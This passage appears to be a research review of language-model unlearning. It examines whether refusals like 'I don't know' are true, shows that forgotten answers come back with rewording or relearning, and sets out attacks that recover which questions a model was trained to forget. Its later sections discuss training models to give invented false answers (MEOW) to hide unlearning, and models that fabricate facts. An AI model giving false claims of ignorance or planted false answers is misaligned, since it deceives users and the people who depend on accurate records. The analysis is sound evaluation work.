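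Liao and colleagues cite the scope experiment as evidence that TRU's reasoning ability is genuine. The experiment does show that the wording of the targets affects what the model refuses, and comparison with the version without reasoning shows that the extra text is useful. But the extra text can be useful even if it only follows a template. Writing a few sentences about the question before committing to a refusal may help the model separate questions about Buddhism from questions about pathogens, even if those sentences misdescribe why it refuses.

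## Whether "I don't know" is true after unlearning

Some of TOFU's stock refusals, such as "That hasn't been included in my training data", stay false whatever unlearning does. "I don't know" is false when refusal training starts, but it could become true if the training also removes the fact from the model.

Suppose an unlearned model answers "I don't know" when asked what Tomas Ferrow's mother did for a living. There are three claims one might want to make about it:

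- The model replies that it doesn't know.
- The model can't produce the fact, however someone asks.
- Nothing of the fact remains inside the model.

The reply settles only the first claim. Testing whether the model can still produce the fact requires asking in other ways, such as with multiple-choice questions. Testing whether anything remains requires examining the model's internal activity, or training it further to see whether the fact returns. A model can also lack a fact without saying so, as TOFU's retain models do when they make up names for the parents of an author they were never trained on.

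Whether "I don't know" is true after unlearning depends partly on how people use the phrase. A person who can't recall a name may truthfully say "I don't know" even if a hint would bring it back. For someone chatting with a model, it may be enough that the model can't produce the fact, but what remains in the weights also matters to someone with a right to erasure.

### Measuring honesty

Gu and colleagues define an honest unlearned model as one that has really lost the targeted knowledge, consistently admits the loss, and stays useful and honest about what it retains. Under this definition, a model is dishonest if it confidently reproduces a fact it was meant to forget, invents a substitute, or gives up a refusal when the user rewords the question or presses mildly.

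The experiments use WMDP's questions about hazardous biology. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version measures remaining knowledge, and guessing would give 25 percent. The refusal rate is the share of about 1,200 open-ended questions that the model refuses, with refusals detected using a list of phrases. A follow-up question comes after each refusal: "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" A "yes" or another refusal counts as persistence.

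Another test adds "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. A model might choose it only because of its position, so a control replaces it with "I like the weather in California." A model that chose "I don't know" for its meaning should then stop choosing the fifth option.

Gu and colleagues applied these tests to IDK fine-tuning with the answer-preservation loss, which protects retained answers from refusals. After this training, Zephyr-7B refused fairly often, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed high. They give exact figures for a second model, which they call Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another.

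| Second model, percent | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous questions answered correctly, multiple choice | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Open-ended questions refused | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| Refusals that persisted after the follow-up | 94.1 | 35.5 |
| Open-ended questions refused both times | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| "I don't know" option chosen | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| Weather sentence chosen in its place | 2.4 | 1.9 |

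The training barely changed what the model knew. The model refused more than twice as often, but so few of its refusals persisted that it refused both times no more often than before. It also did not choose "I don't know" more often in multiple choice, so what it learned about refusing open-ended questions did not carry over to that format.

The weather control gave a worse result on Zephyr. With the options in random order, the refusal-trained model chose "I don't know" 22 percent of the time and the weather sentence 20 percent, about what random choice among five options would give. Before training, the figures were 10 and 4 percent. The model may simply have lost the ability to handle the format, since its instruction-following score on a set of commonsense questions had fallen from 99 to 27 percent.

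Gu and colleagues call these refusals "shallow and deceptive". The evidence that they are shallow is good, but "deceptive" is harder to justify. Their training refusals include "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which isn't a claim of ignorance. If a model gives this reply and then answers "No" when asked whether it is sure it doesn't know, it hasn't contradicted itself, but the test still counts the refusal as abandoned. "No" is also ambiguous, since it can mean "No, I don't know".

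### ReVa

A refusal can also be unstable when the knowledge is mostly gone. Gu and colleagues first unlearned the hazardous biology with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representations, and then trained the model to refuse. It refused 63 percent of the open-ended questions, but only 26 percent both times it was asked. Whether a model sticks to its reply is therefore a poor guide to whether it still knows something.

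Their remedy, ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), also starts from a model unlearned with RMU, but it trains the model's internal activity instead of its words. The first step is to find out what that activity looks like when the model admits ignorance. Gu and colleagues ask it 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, with strong instructions to admit uncertainty. They record the activity at the last position before the reply, and average it over the questions to get a vector $r$ for each layer. They then train the model on texts from the forget set with the loss

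$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t=1}^{L(x)} \left\lVert M_\theta(t; x) - c\,r \right\rVert^2\right]$$

where $L(x)$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$, $M_\theta(t;x)$ is the activity at token $t$ in the chosen layer, and $c$ sets the length of the target. The loss is small when forgotten material puts the model into roughly the state it was in when it faced an unanswerable question. A heavily weighted retain loss protects everything else. Training took about six minutes on two graphics cards, compared with three and a half hours for IDK fine-tuning with answer preservation.

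| Zephyr-7B, percent | Multiple-choice accuracy | Refused | Refused both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 64.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU, then refusal training | Not given | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 30.6 | 60.9 | 45.4 |
| BLUR (a method related to RMU), then ReVa | Not given | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| ReVa alone | 64.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

After RMU, ReVa produced about as many refusals as ordinary refusal training, and they held up much better. The model also answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 before unlearning. Gu and colleagues describe the result of ReVa alone as superficial refusal, but the model refused only 2.4 percent of the time. ReVa evidently depends on the earlier erasure, though the experiment doesn't show why.

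With further rewordings of the question, the refusal rate fell from 64 percent in the first round to 25 percent in the fifth. The model may not have been recovering the knowledge, since its multiple-choice accuracy was close to guessing. Many of the later answers may have been made up, but Gu and colleagues don't report whether they were correct. ReVa also didn't teach the model to choose "I don't know" in multiple choice. The model chose it about 3 percent of the time, as often as it chose the weather sentence.

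### What remains inside

Multiple-choice questions still depend on what the model outputs. Lee and colleagues looked for the facts inside the model with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one model into another. This method requires both the original model, which has learned the facts, and the retain model, which hasn't.

To test whether unlearning has erased the answer "She repaired clocks", Lee and colleagues would give the original model the question and the words "She repaired", and record the log-probability of "clocks". They would then replace the activity at that position in one layer with the retain model's activity. If the log-probability drops, the original activity carried information about clocks that the retain model lacks. They would then repeat the replacement with the unlearned model's activity. The drop should be just as large if unlearning has erased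 the fact, but the log-probability should hardly change if the fact is still there, because the original model can use the copied activity to predict "clocks".

Let $D_{\text{ret}}(l)$ be the drop at layer $l$ with the retain model's activity and $D_{\text{unl}}(l)$ the drop with the unlearned model's. The erasure score for one fact is

$$\frac{\sum_l D_{\text{ret}}(l)\;\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\text{unl}}(l)}{D_{\text{ret}}(l)},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l D_{\text{ret}}(l)}$$

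where clip limits the ratio to the range from 0 to 1. The sum includes only layers where $D_{\text{ret}}(l)$ is above 0.05. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retain model.

In one example, an IDK-DPO model was supposed to forget that an author writes historical fiction. At one of the later layers, the retain model's activity lowered the log-probability by 1.30 and the unlearned model's by 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.21. A simpler method, which translates each layer's activity directly into words, gave a score of 0.80 for the same fact. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning had changed the form of the information, so direct translation failed, but the original model's remaining layers could still use it.

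The test used Llama-3.2-1B after it had unlearned 10 percent of TOFU. For comparison, a model trained on half of the forgotten authors scored 0.50, and a cutoff of 0.77 best separated models that had learned the facts from models that hadn't.

IDK fine-tuning scored between 0.04 and 0.25, depending on its settings. All of these scores are far below that of a model that really had learned half the facts, so "I don't know" is mostly false after IDK fine-tuning. IDK-DPO scored 0.69 at the settings that did best on forgetting, privacy and utility combined. It erased far more, as expected from a method that trains against the old answer, but still fell short of the cutoff. The historical fiction example is therefore unusually bad compared with IDK-DPO's best average.

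Lee and colleagues also broke down the results of one IDK fine-tuned model by type of question.

| Type of fact | Questions | Erasure score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.62 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.03 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.04 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.05 |
| Description | 162 | 0.04 |

They suggest that "I don't know" negates a yes-or-no answer, so learning it changes the model more deeply. A simpler possibility is that "yes" is the first word of its answer, so the test examines the position where the model has learned to begin a refusal. A name or title usually comes later, after the test has supplied the start of the correct answer. If so, the 0.62 partly reflects the learned refusal, and the other rows better indicate how much knowledge the training removed.

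The test is demanding in that an ordinary user wouldn't know the wording it supplies to lead up to the fact. It also covers only short facts from TOFU.

### How quickly the answers return

Further training is another way to check for remaining knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors, then trained it on harmless questions to see whether the forgotten answers returned. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. The harmless questions had the same form but were about authors the model was supposed to remember, so they contained none of the forgotten names.

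Yoon and colleagues group IDK fine-tuning and DPO as "safety training" because both suppress answers with refusals. In the experiment, models trained with these methods stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO. But once the harmless training began, they recovered almost all the names within a few steps. The gradient ascent and NPO models were also vulnerable, but less so.

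A retain model given the same harmless training recovered no names at any check, up to 47 steps, so the names that the unlearned models recovered must have come from knowledge left in them.

A likely explanation is that the harmless questions undid the refusal. If a model still has the fact and has only learned to say "I don't know", then training it to answer the question about Ada Brenn's mother may be enough to make it answer the one about Tomas Ferrow's. This could easily happen by accident when a customer adapts a model for another purpose. Yoon and colleagues point out that a company that lets customers adapt its models could screen out training data about a forgotten person, but would find it much harder to spot harmless questions of the same form.

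### Training forgetting and refusal as separate aims

IDK fine-tuning uses a single loss both to make the model refuse and to remove the knowledge, but it mostly makes the model refuse. Two methods from 2026 use a separate mechanism for each aim.

In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) change the weights to remove the knowledge and use a filter to refuse. They aim for what a summary of the paper calls an "unknown" state, in which producing text is like drawing words at random from a dictionary. They don't train against particular answers, because the same knowledge can support many others.

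To measure this, they use a quantity from physics called free energy. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_v$. The free energy is

$$E = -T \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant called the temperature. High scores give a low free energy, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the model has a confident answer. Training pushes the energy above one limit on forgotten material and keeps it below another on retained material. Both limits come from the original model's own scores. When someone later uses the model, the filter averages the highest energies in the reply. If the average exceeds a threshold, the filter replaces the reply with a prepared refusal.

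Free energy is an imperfect measure of ignorance. Suppose $T = 1$ and the vocabulary has only three words, with scores of 5 for "repaired", 1 for "taught" and 1 for "sold". The energy is about −5.0, and "repaired" has a probability of 0.96. Lowering its score to 1 raises the energy to −2.1 and makes the three words equally likely, as intended. But subtracting 4 from all three original scores raises the energy further, to −1.0, and leaves every probability unchanged. A model could therefore satisfy the energy limit and trigger the filter while still assigning the old answer the same probability as before.

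The other measurements suggest this isn't what happened. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning 10 percent of TOFU, apparently on a ten-point scale. Erasure combines four measures on the forget set, including extraction strength and the probability of the reworded true answer, which wouldn't improve if all scores fell equally.

| Method | Erasure | Retention | Quality of replies about forgotten authors |
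| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.07 | 7.46 | 6.14 |
| DPO with a retain loss | 6.12 | 6.83 | 7.28 |
| Distinguishable Deletion | 9.55 | 7.43 | 8.68 |

Distinguishable Deletion did better than DPO in all three columns, but this may not be a comparison with IDK-DPO, because the main text doesn't specify DPO's preferred answer. The filter also detected every forgotten question in the test, including under adversarial prompts. However, it inserts refusals that people wrote in advance, which makes the reply quality less impressive. Anyone running the model on their own computer could leave the filter out and get whatever the altered weights produce.

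Chen and colleagues pursue both aims by changing the weights of models that take images as well as text. One loss applies NPO only to the words that state the fact, such as "Jasper Norwood" in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood".

A second loss teaches the refusal. The model generates its own replies to a forgotten question, and a frozen copy, instructed that it has no information about the person, provides the next-token probabilities the model is trained to match. The copy still retains the name and might complete it if a reply already ends in "Jasper", so Chen and colleagues remove the forgotten words from the copy's predictions.

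They tested the method on invented people with photographs, and repeated the test with parts of the method removed. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. In the forced test, the model must choose one of four options and can't refuse.

| Version | Forgotten, correct (%) | Forgotten, correct when forced (%) | Refusal quality (0–5) | Retained, correct (%) | Retained, refused (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
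| Before unlearning | 61.7 | 64.2 | – | 59.8 | – |
| Full method | 5.0 | 15.8 | 4.4 | 62.3 | 1.2 |
| No forgetting loss | 42.5 | 50.0 | 4.1 | 49.2 | 0.5 |
| No refusal loss | 53.3 | 58.3 | 1.1 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| Forgotten words left in the copy's predictions | 16.7 | 21.7 | 4.5 | 57.0 | 0.4 |

The version without a forgetting loss had the familiar problem of giving good refusals but still choosing the right answer half the time when it had to choose. Adding the forgetting loss greatly improved forgetting and slightly improved the refusals.

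However, the effects of the two losses aren't as separate as their names suggest. The forgetting loss alone lowered forced accuracy by only 6 points, and the refusal loss alone lowered it by 14, but together they lowered it by 48. Each loss seems to depend on the other, and the paper doesn't fully explain why.

The full method's forced accuracy is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so ruling out the model's choice could help someone find the right answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by discarding the model's first choice and guessing among the other three options. That gave 28 percent accuracy, so it helps very little.

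In another control, they instructed the model from before unlearning to answer "I don't know". Its weights hadn't changed, so it had lost no knowledge, yet its forced accuracy fell from 64 to 43 percent. Some of the full method's drop may also come from a tendency to refuse. The paper also scores honest refusal by counting the questions a model refuses and also gets wrong when forced to answer. The full method scored 58, and the model that was only following an instruction scored 57.

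Some of the knowledge also survived unlearning. On a separate test with reworded questions and altered photographs, the 8-billion-parameter model still answered 40 percent correctly, compared with 61 percent before unlearning. Rewording alone had little effect in another test (4 percent), so the altered photographs probably account for most of the 40 percent. A smaller model from the same family fell to 7.5 percent on the test with both changes. Chen and colleagues didn't compare their method with IDK fine-tuning or IDK-DPO.

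### When a refusal may be enough

Some developers may not need "I don't know" to be true. Suppose a company runs a chatbot on its own servers and doesn't want it to reveal a private person's home address. Customers can ask the chatbot questions, but they can't retrain the model or copy its internal activity. If it reliably refuses to give the address, the address stays private even if the weights still contain it.

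Gu and colleagues draw a distinction that supports this argument, though they don't make the argument themselves. They use a follow-up question to imitate a typical user who asks again, whereas researchers testing robustness usually assume an attacker who will try anything. They also note that any claim of robustness depends on a particular threat, since even a retrained model can be vulnerable to strong enough extraction attacks.

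The argument holds only if the refusals are reliable, and many of those tested so far are not. A model that refuses 15 percent of questions, or drops most of its refusals when a user asks whether it is sure, fails with ordinary customers too. Rewording the questions also brought back some of the forgotten answers after IDK fine-tuning in the experiments on knowledge editing. The argument no longer applies once the company releases the weights or lets customers train the model on their own data.

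A developer who relies on refusal could at least avoid a false claim by training the model to decline instead of professing ignorance.

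## What refusals reveal about the forgotten material

A refusal can keep an answer secret but still reveal that something was hidden. Suppose a clinic's chatbot can name every patient's doctor and treatment, and one patient, Tomas Ferrow, asks the clinic to remove his treatment from the model. The chatbot tells a receptionist about other patients' treatments, but when she asks about Ferrow's, it replies "I don't know", although it readily names his doctor. She can tell that his treatment was hidden without learning what it was.

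Narrower questions could reveal more. If the chatbot answers "No" when she asks whether any other patient takes HIV medication, but refuses when she asks about Ferrow, she can guess that Ferrow takes it.

An outsider might learn three different things from an unlearned model:

- that unlearning took place
- whom or what it concerned
- the forgotten answer itself

Tests of whether facts remain in a model, such as retraining it or rewording the questions, check only whether the answer can be recovered. Even completely erasing the facts about Ferrow's treatment wouldn't protect him if the chatbot then refused only the questions about him.

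### Detecting that unlearning took place

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a simple classifier to distinguish the outputs of original models from those of their unlearned versions. It was more than 90 percent accurate even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. The researchers used RMU and NPO, neither of which trains a model to refuse, so refusals aren't the only trace unlearning can leave.

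An outsider's ability to detect unlearning depends heavily on what they can see. According to Papernotes' summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, the classifier recognised NPO from text alone 99 to 100 percent of the time on Zephyr-7B. For RMU on the same model, it scored 54 percent on unrelated questions, close to chance, and did much better only with access to the model's internal activity. The classifier also learned from examples of output with and without unlearning, which an ordinary customer wouldn't have.

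This leak may do little harm by itself, because a company that publishes a policy on erasure requests has already disclosed that it makes its models forget things.

### Searching for the forgotten questions

The idea that deletion can expose the deleted record predates today's chatbots. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) compared a model's predicted probabilities before and after a deletion. In several cases, this was a more reliable way to detect that a record had been in the training data than the usual attack on a single model. But the comparison requires both versions of the model.

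Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, try to find out which questions a model was trained to forget, whether or not the answers remain in the model. Their method requires access only to the unlearned model. An outsider can send it questions and read the replies, but can't see probabilities and has neither the original model nor the forget set. The outsider does have the retained questions, some of which must mention the forgotten person or company.

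The experiments tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B with three unlearning methods, IDK-DPO, NPO and LUNAR. They used TOFU, PISTOL's invented contracts, and DUSK, a benchmark in which the forget and retain sets share some knowledge. The target was one person in TOFU and DUSK, and a pair of companies in PISTOL. The models had to forget the answers to some questions about the target and keep answering the others.

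Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, make the model's internal activity on forgotten questions resemble its activity on questions it can't or won't answer. These reference questions are either harmful requests that the model already declines, or questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. If $a(x)$ is the activity in one layer for question $x$, the method first computes the difference between the two averages:

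$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{ref}}} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} a(x)$$

Here $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the set of reference questions and $D_f$ is the forget set. Training then adjusts a single matrix until the activity on each forgotten question is close to $a(x) + r$, while keeping the activity on retained questions the same.

Suppose the activity consists of only two numbers, which average (4, 1) on forgotten questions and (1, 3) on reference questions. Then $r$ is (−3, 2), and a forgotten question at (4.5, 1.2) moves to (1.5, 3.2). It now differs from the reference average by (0.5, 0.2), just as it differed from the forgotten average before, so the activity keeps some information about which question it was. This may be why LUNAR's refusals are specific. When Shen and colleagues asked for the date of a contract in PISTOL, the LUNAR model generated a refusal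 that named both companies and stated that the date couldn't be determined. The IDK-DPO model output "I'm not sure what you're asking", and the NPO model output a fabricated date.

Shen and colleagues want an unlearned model to behave like a retrained one, which they say openly states that it can't answer. But in this example, their retrained model also made up a date. LUNAR's reply is more honest than an invented date, but it also reveals exactly which contract the model can't discuss.

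A developer could run the search by Au and colleagues as an audit before releasing a model. The search combines names and question forms from the retained questions, so that a question about one author's birthplace becomes the same question about every author. It scores each reply by how closely it resembles a refusal. It then tests the names that attract refusals more often, and relies less on question forms that the model refuses for everyone. To choose between the leading names, it tests each with the same number of questions and compares the refusal rates. Finally, it tries every question form with the chosen name and lists the ones the model refuses.

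The search identified the right target in every test. With the same number of questions chosen at random, the success rate was 85 percent on DUSK, 30 percent on PISTOL and 19 percent on TOFU.

The next table shows how well the search reconstructed the forgotten questions. "Recovered" is the share of forgotten questions that appear on the final list, and "precision" is the share of the list that was forgotten. The last column gives the word overlap.

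| Method | Dataset | Recovered | Precision | Overlap with forgotten answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDK-DPO | DUSK | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| IDK-DPO | PISTOL | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| IDK-DPO | TOFU | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| NPO | DUSK | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| NPO | PISTOL | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| NPO | TOFU | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| LUNAR | DUSK | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LUNAR | PISTOL | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
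| LUNAR | TOFU | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.24 |

Averaged over the three methods, the search recovered 86 percent of the forgotten questions on DUSK, 95 percent on PISTOL and 87 percent on TOFU. It found fewer of the forgotten questions with LUNAR than with IDK-DPO and NPO, but also returned fewer wrong ones. Au and colleagues think this is because IDK-DPO and NPO spread refusals more broadly around the target.

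Finding the target is more impressive than reconstructing the questions. The recovery rates are consistent with forget sets of just 7 questions on TOFU, 8 on DUSK and 17 on PISTOL. PISTOL has 34 question forms, so someone who knew the right pair of companies could recover every forgotten question by listing all 34, with a precision of about 50 percent. The search averaged 66 percent. On TOFU, the IDK-DPO models may have refused almost every question about the author, which would explain the perfect recovery and low precision. Their refusals would then identify the person but give little indication of which questions the developer had removed.

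The scoring was also lenient. A language model counted a reconstructed question as correct if it concerned the same person and topic as a forgotten one. For example, "Are all of Jaime Vasquez's books set in the same region?" counted as recovering a question about where he finds inspiration for his novels. Au and colleagues wrote instructions for a stricter judge, which required both questions to be about the same fact, but their results use the lenient one.

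Au and colleagues report that the search needs up to 99.7 percent fewer queries than trying every combination. On TOFU, it took 2,488 queries, compared with 804,138 possible combinations of 223 names and 3,606 differently worded questions. Most of the saving comes from removing duplicates, because many of the questions are rewordings of each other. Au and colleagues merged them into 74 forms and kept the 30 with short factual answers, which left only 6,690 combinations.

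### How far the result reaches

The perfect identification score covers 27 combinations of model, method and dataset, but only three targets: the author Jaime Vasquez on TOFU, one person on DUSK and one pair of companies on PISTOL.

Au and colleagues also made models forget two people at once, using two pairs of names on each of TOFU and DUSK. The search always ranked both forgotten people above everyone else. But it also had to estimate how many people the model had forgotten, and it returned exactly two names in only 26 of 36 runs.

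The search also requires the target to be among the candidates. Vasquez was among them because the models were supposed to keep answering some questions about him. If everything about a person is erased, they might not appear in any retained question, and Au and colleagues expect the search to be much harder in that case. But if the receptionist already suspects Ferrow, she doesn't need a search and only has to compare the replies about him with those about other patients.

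Access to the retained questions is another strong assumption, because a clinic's training data, unlike TOFU's questions, is not public. An outsider could still guess many of the clinic's questions, since patients everywhere have doctors, appointments and treatments.

The search also depends on the model rarely refusing other questions, as is the case after training on TOFU's confident answers. A refusal would probably stand out less in a general chatbot that often says it doesn't know about private people.

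### Why NPO left a signal

Surprisingly, the search worked on NPO, which has no preferred answer. The made-up contract date in Shen and colleagues' example wouldn't count as a refusal. Yet Au and colleagues recovered an average of 94 percent of the questions forgotten with NPO across the datasets, using a score based only on refusals. They describe NPO as spreading refusals but don't explain where those refusals come from.

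The refusals may come from the models' earlier training. Developers train chat models to decline some requests, so when NPO makes the old answer unlikely, an apology may be one of the most likely replies left. The effect could depend on the model and the training settings, which would explain why other experiments with NPO produced fluent false answers.

The score itself may be another cause. It counts a reply as a refusal if the reply contains any of a long list of phrases or is close in meaning to one of 21 sample refusals. The phrases include "doesn't include" and "doesn't have", so a false statement that a contract "doesn't include a penalty clause" would count as a refusal. This could expose the target only if such phrases were more common in replies about the forgotten pair than in replies about other companies.

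Publishing a sample of NPO's replies would probably settle the question. Until then, the result is weak evidence that models generally refuse after unlearning without a refusal target.

### Over-refusal can hide the target and mark its surroundings

When refusal spreads to similar questions, the forgotten ones become harder to pick out. On PISTOL, models made to forget a contract between two companies also refused questions about one of those companies' contracts with others, and sometimes questions that named the two companies in reverse order. Asking all 18,216 possible questions identified the right pair only 89 percent of the time, because several neighbouring pairs looked just as suspicious.

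The adaptive search overcame this with a final round that tested every leading candidate on the same number of questions. Without that round, it never identified the PISTOL pair more than 75 percent of the time, regardless of the number of questions. Over-refusal therefore made the target harder to find but didn't conceal it. Even a wrong guess could be informative, since a neighbouring pair often includes one of the right companies.

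Mild over-refusal can also point to a forgotten subject. *Unlearning That Lasts* tested JensUn, which trains a model to reply "No idea", on 400 retained questions about subjects close to the forgotten events, each worded ten ways. Only 4.2 percent of the 4,000 replies were refusals or repeated fragments of one, but the rate was 0.5 percent for questions about space missions and 9.0 percent for those related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

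Someone who compared these rates could guess that the model had forgotten something about the Cod Wars, even though it answered about nine in ten of the related questions. Searching the replies for "No idea" wouldn't have helped, because that exact phrase never appeared. The retain loss included the 400 questions, so refusals might be more common on related questions that the model hadn't trained on.

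The usual measures of forgetting don't detect this problem. On PISTOL, NPO's replies had no words in common with the forgotten answers, which is a perfect score, but the search still recovered 96 percent of the forgotten questions. A refusal also gets an almost perfect score, and refusals are what the search looks for.

A model can even give forgotten answers while its refusals reveal which questions it was meant to forget. The overlap of 0.44 for IDK-DPO on TOFU is an average over models that differed widely, so at least one of them must have given much of the forgotten answers. The search still recovered all the forgotten questions from these models' refusals. Perhaps a model answered some questions in their original wording but refused the simplified versions that the search used.

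### Making refusals less conspicuous

Developers can easily vary the wording of refusals to make them harder to recognise. They seem free to choose the phrase, since forgetting with JensUn was just as complete when the target was "Don't know that" instead of "No idea". But Au and colleagues expect this defence to fail against someone who recognises many kinds of refusal and asks several questions. They didn't test this or any other defence.

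A model could instead give the kind of answer a retain model would give, which is often a plausible false one. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that such answers are hard to spot. Its test, FUMA, used models that had unlearned a single question through gradient ascent with a retain loss. GPT-4 was given five questions from TOFU with the model's replies and had to pick the one the model had been trained to forget. It was right 22.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

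This probably overstates how well false answers hide the target, because some of the models hadn't fully forgotten it. Deepak and colleagues trained for 600 passes, after which the model in one of their examples still correctly named Brussels as an author's birthplace. It switched to Montreal only at the next check, after 700. GPT-4 was also given only one reply to each question, whereas Au and colleagues could ask thousands of questions in their search.

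False answers did not hide the forgotten question from someone who had the weights. The question produced unusually large gradients in the adapters used for unlearning, and a method based on these gradients identified it 99 percent of the time. Longer unlearning made the question stand out more. Deepak and colleagues compare this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it. They suggest that training on plausible alternatives might help, but they did not test this.

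In *From Evasion to Concealment*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train models on false answers, explicitly to hide the unlearning. In their example, a model asked for a company's administrator password gives a made-up one instead of refusing. Their method, MEOW, uses ChatGPT to write several false versions of each fact, then keeps those the model has memorised most or least strongly, as measured by word overlap when the model completes part of the answer. It then applies ordinary supervised training to these versions, without a retain set.

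On the 10 percent TOFU set, MEOW gave Llama-2 a forget quality of 0.63, well above the threshold for success, whereas Mekala and colleagues had found almost no forgetting after supervised training on false answers. MEOW's lack of a retain loss may explain the difference, since it lets the model change more, and utility did fall from 0.62 to 0.51. Even with a passing score, an outsider reading the replies might still notice something. On a test that comes closer to measuring this, AltPO's replies passed for one model and failed for another.

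False answers could be dangerous in the clinic. A doctor who reads that Ferrow takes asthma medication might prescribe something that interacts badly with the drugs he actually takes. Inconsistency may also reveal that the answers are false. If a model has learned several false treatments for Ferrow, someone who asks repeatedly may get a different one each time, while the replies about other patients stay the same.

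Refusals would be less conspicuous if the model also admitted ignorance about everything else it didn't know. Au and colleagues' results for LUNAR on Gemma hint at this, since the model refused questions about the forgotten author in the same way as other questions it couldn't answer. With TOFU's original wordings, the search identified the author in only half of the runs on Gemma, and most of the failures involved LUNAR. The protection was only partial, because the search succeeded every time once the researchers merged the reworded questions.

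This approach lets the model be honest if the unlearning really removed the fact. It suits a chatbot with many ordinary gaps in its knowledge. It wouldn't help Ferrow much if the clinic's records were otherwise complete, because his treatment would still be the only one missing.

The clinic could instead have the chatbot refuse every question about any patient's treatment. The receptionist would then learn nothing from its refusal to discuss Ferrow's, and the chatbot wouldn't have to give a false answer. But the category of refused questions must not depend on who asked for erasure. If the chatbot refused only questions about HIV ward patients, each refusal would reveal that the patient was on that ward. A category broad enough to protect Ferrow would also make the chatbot useless to staff who need to look up treatments.
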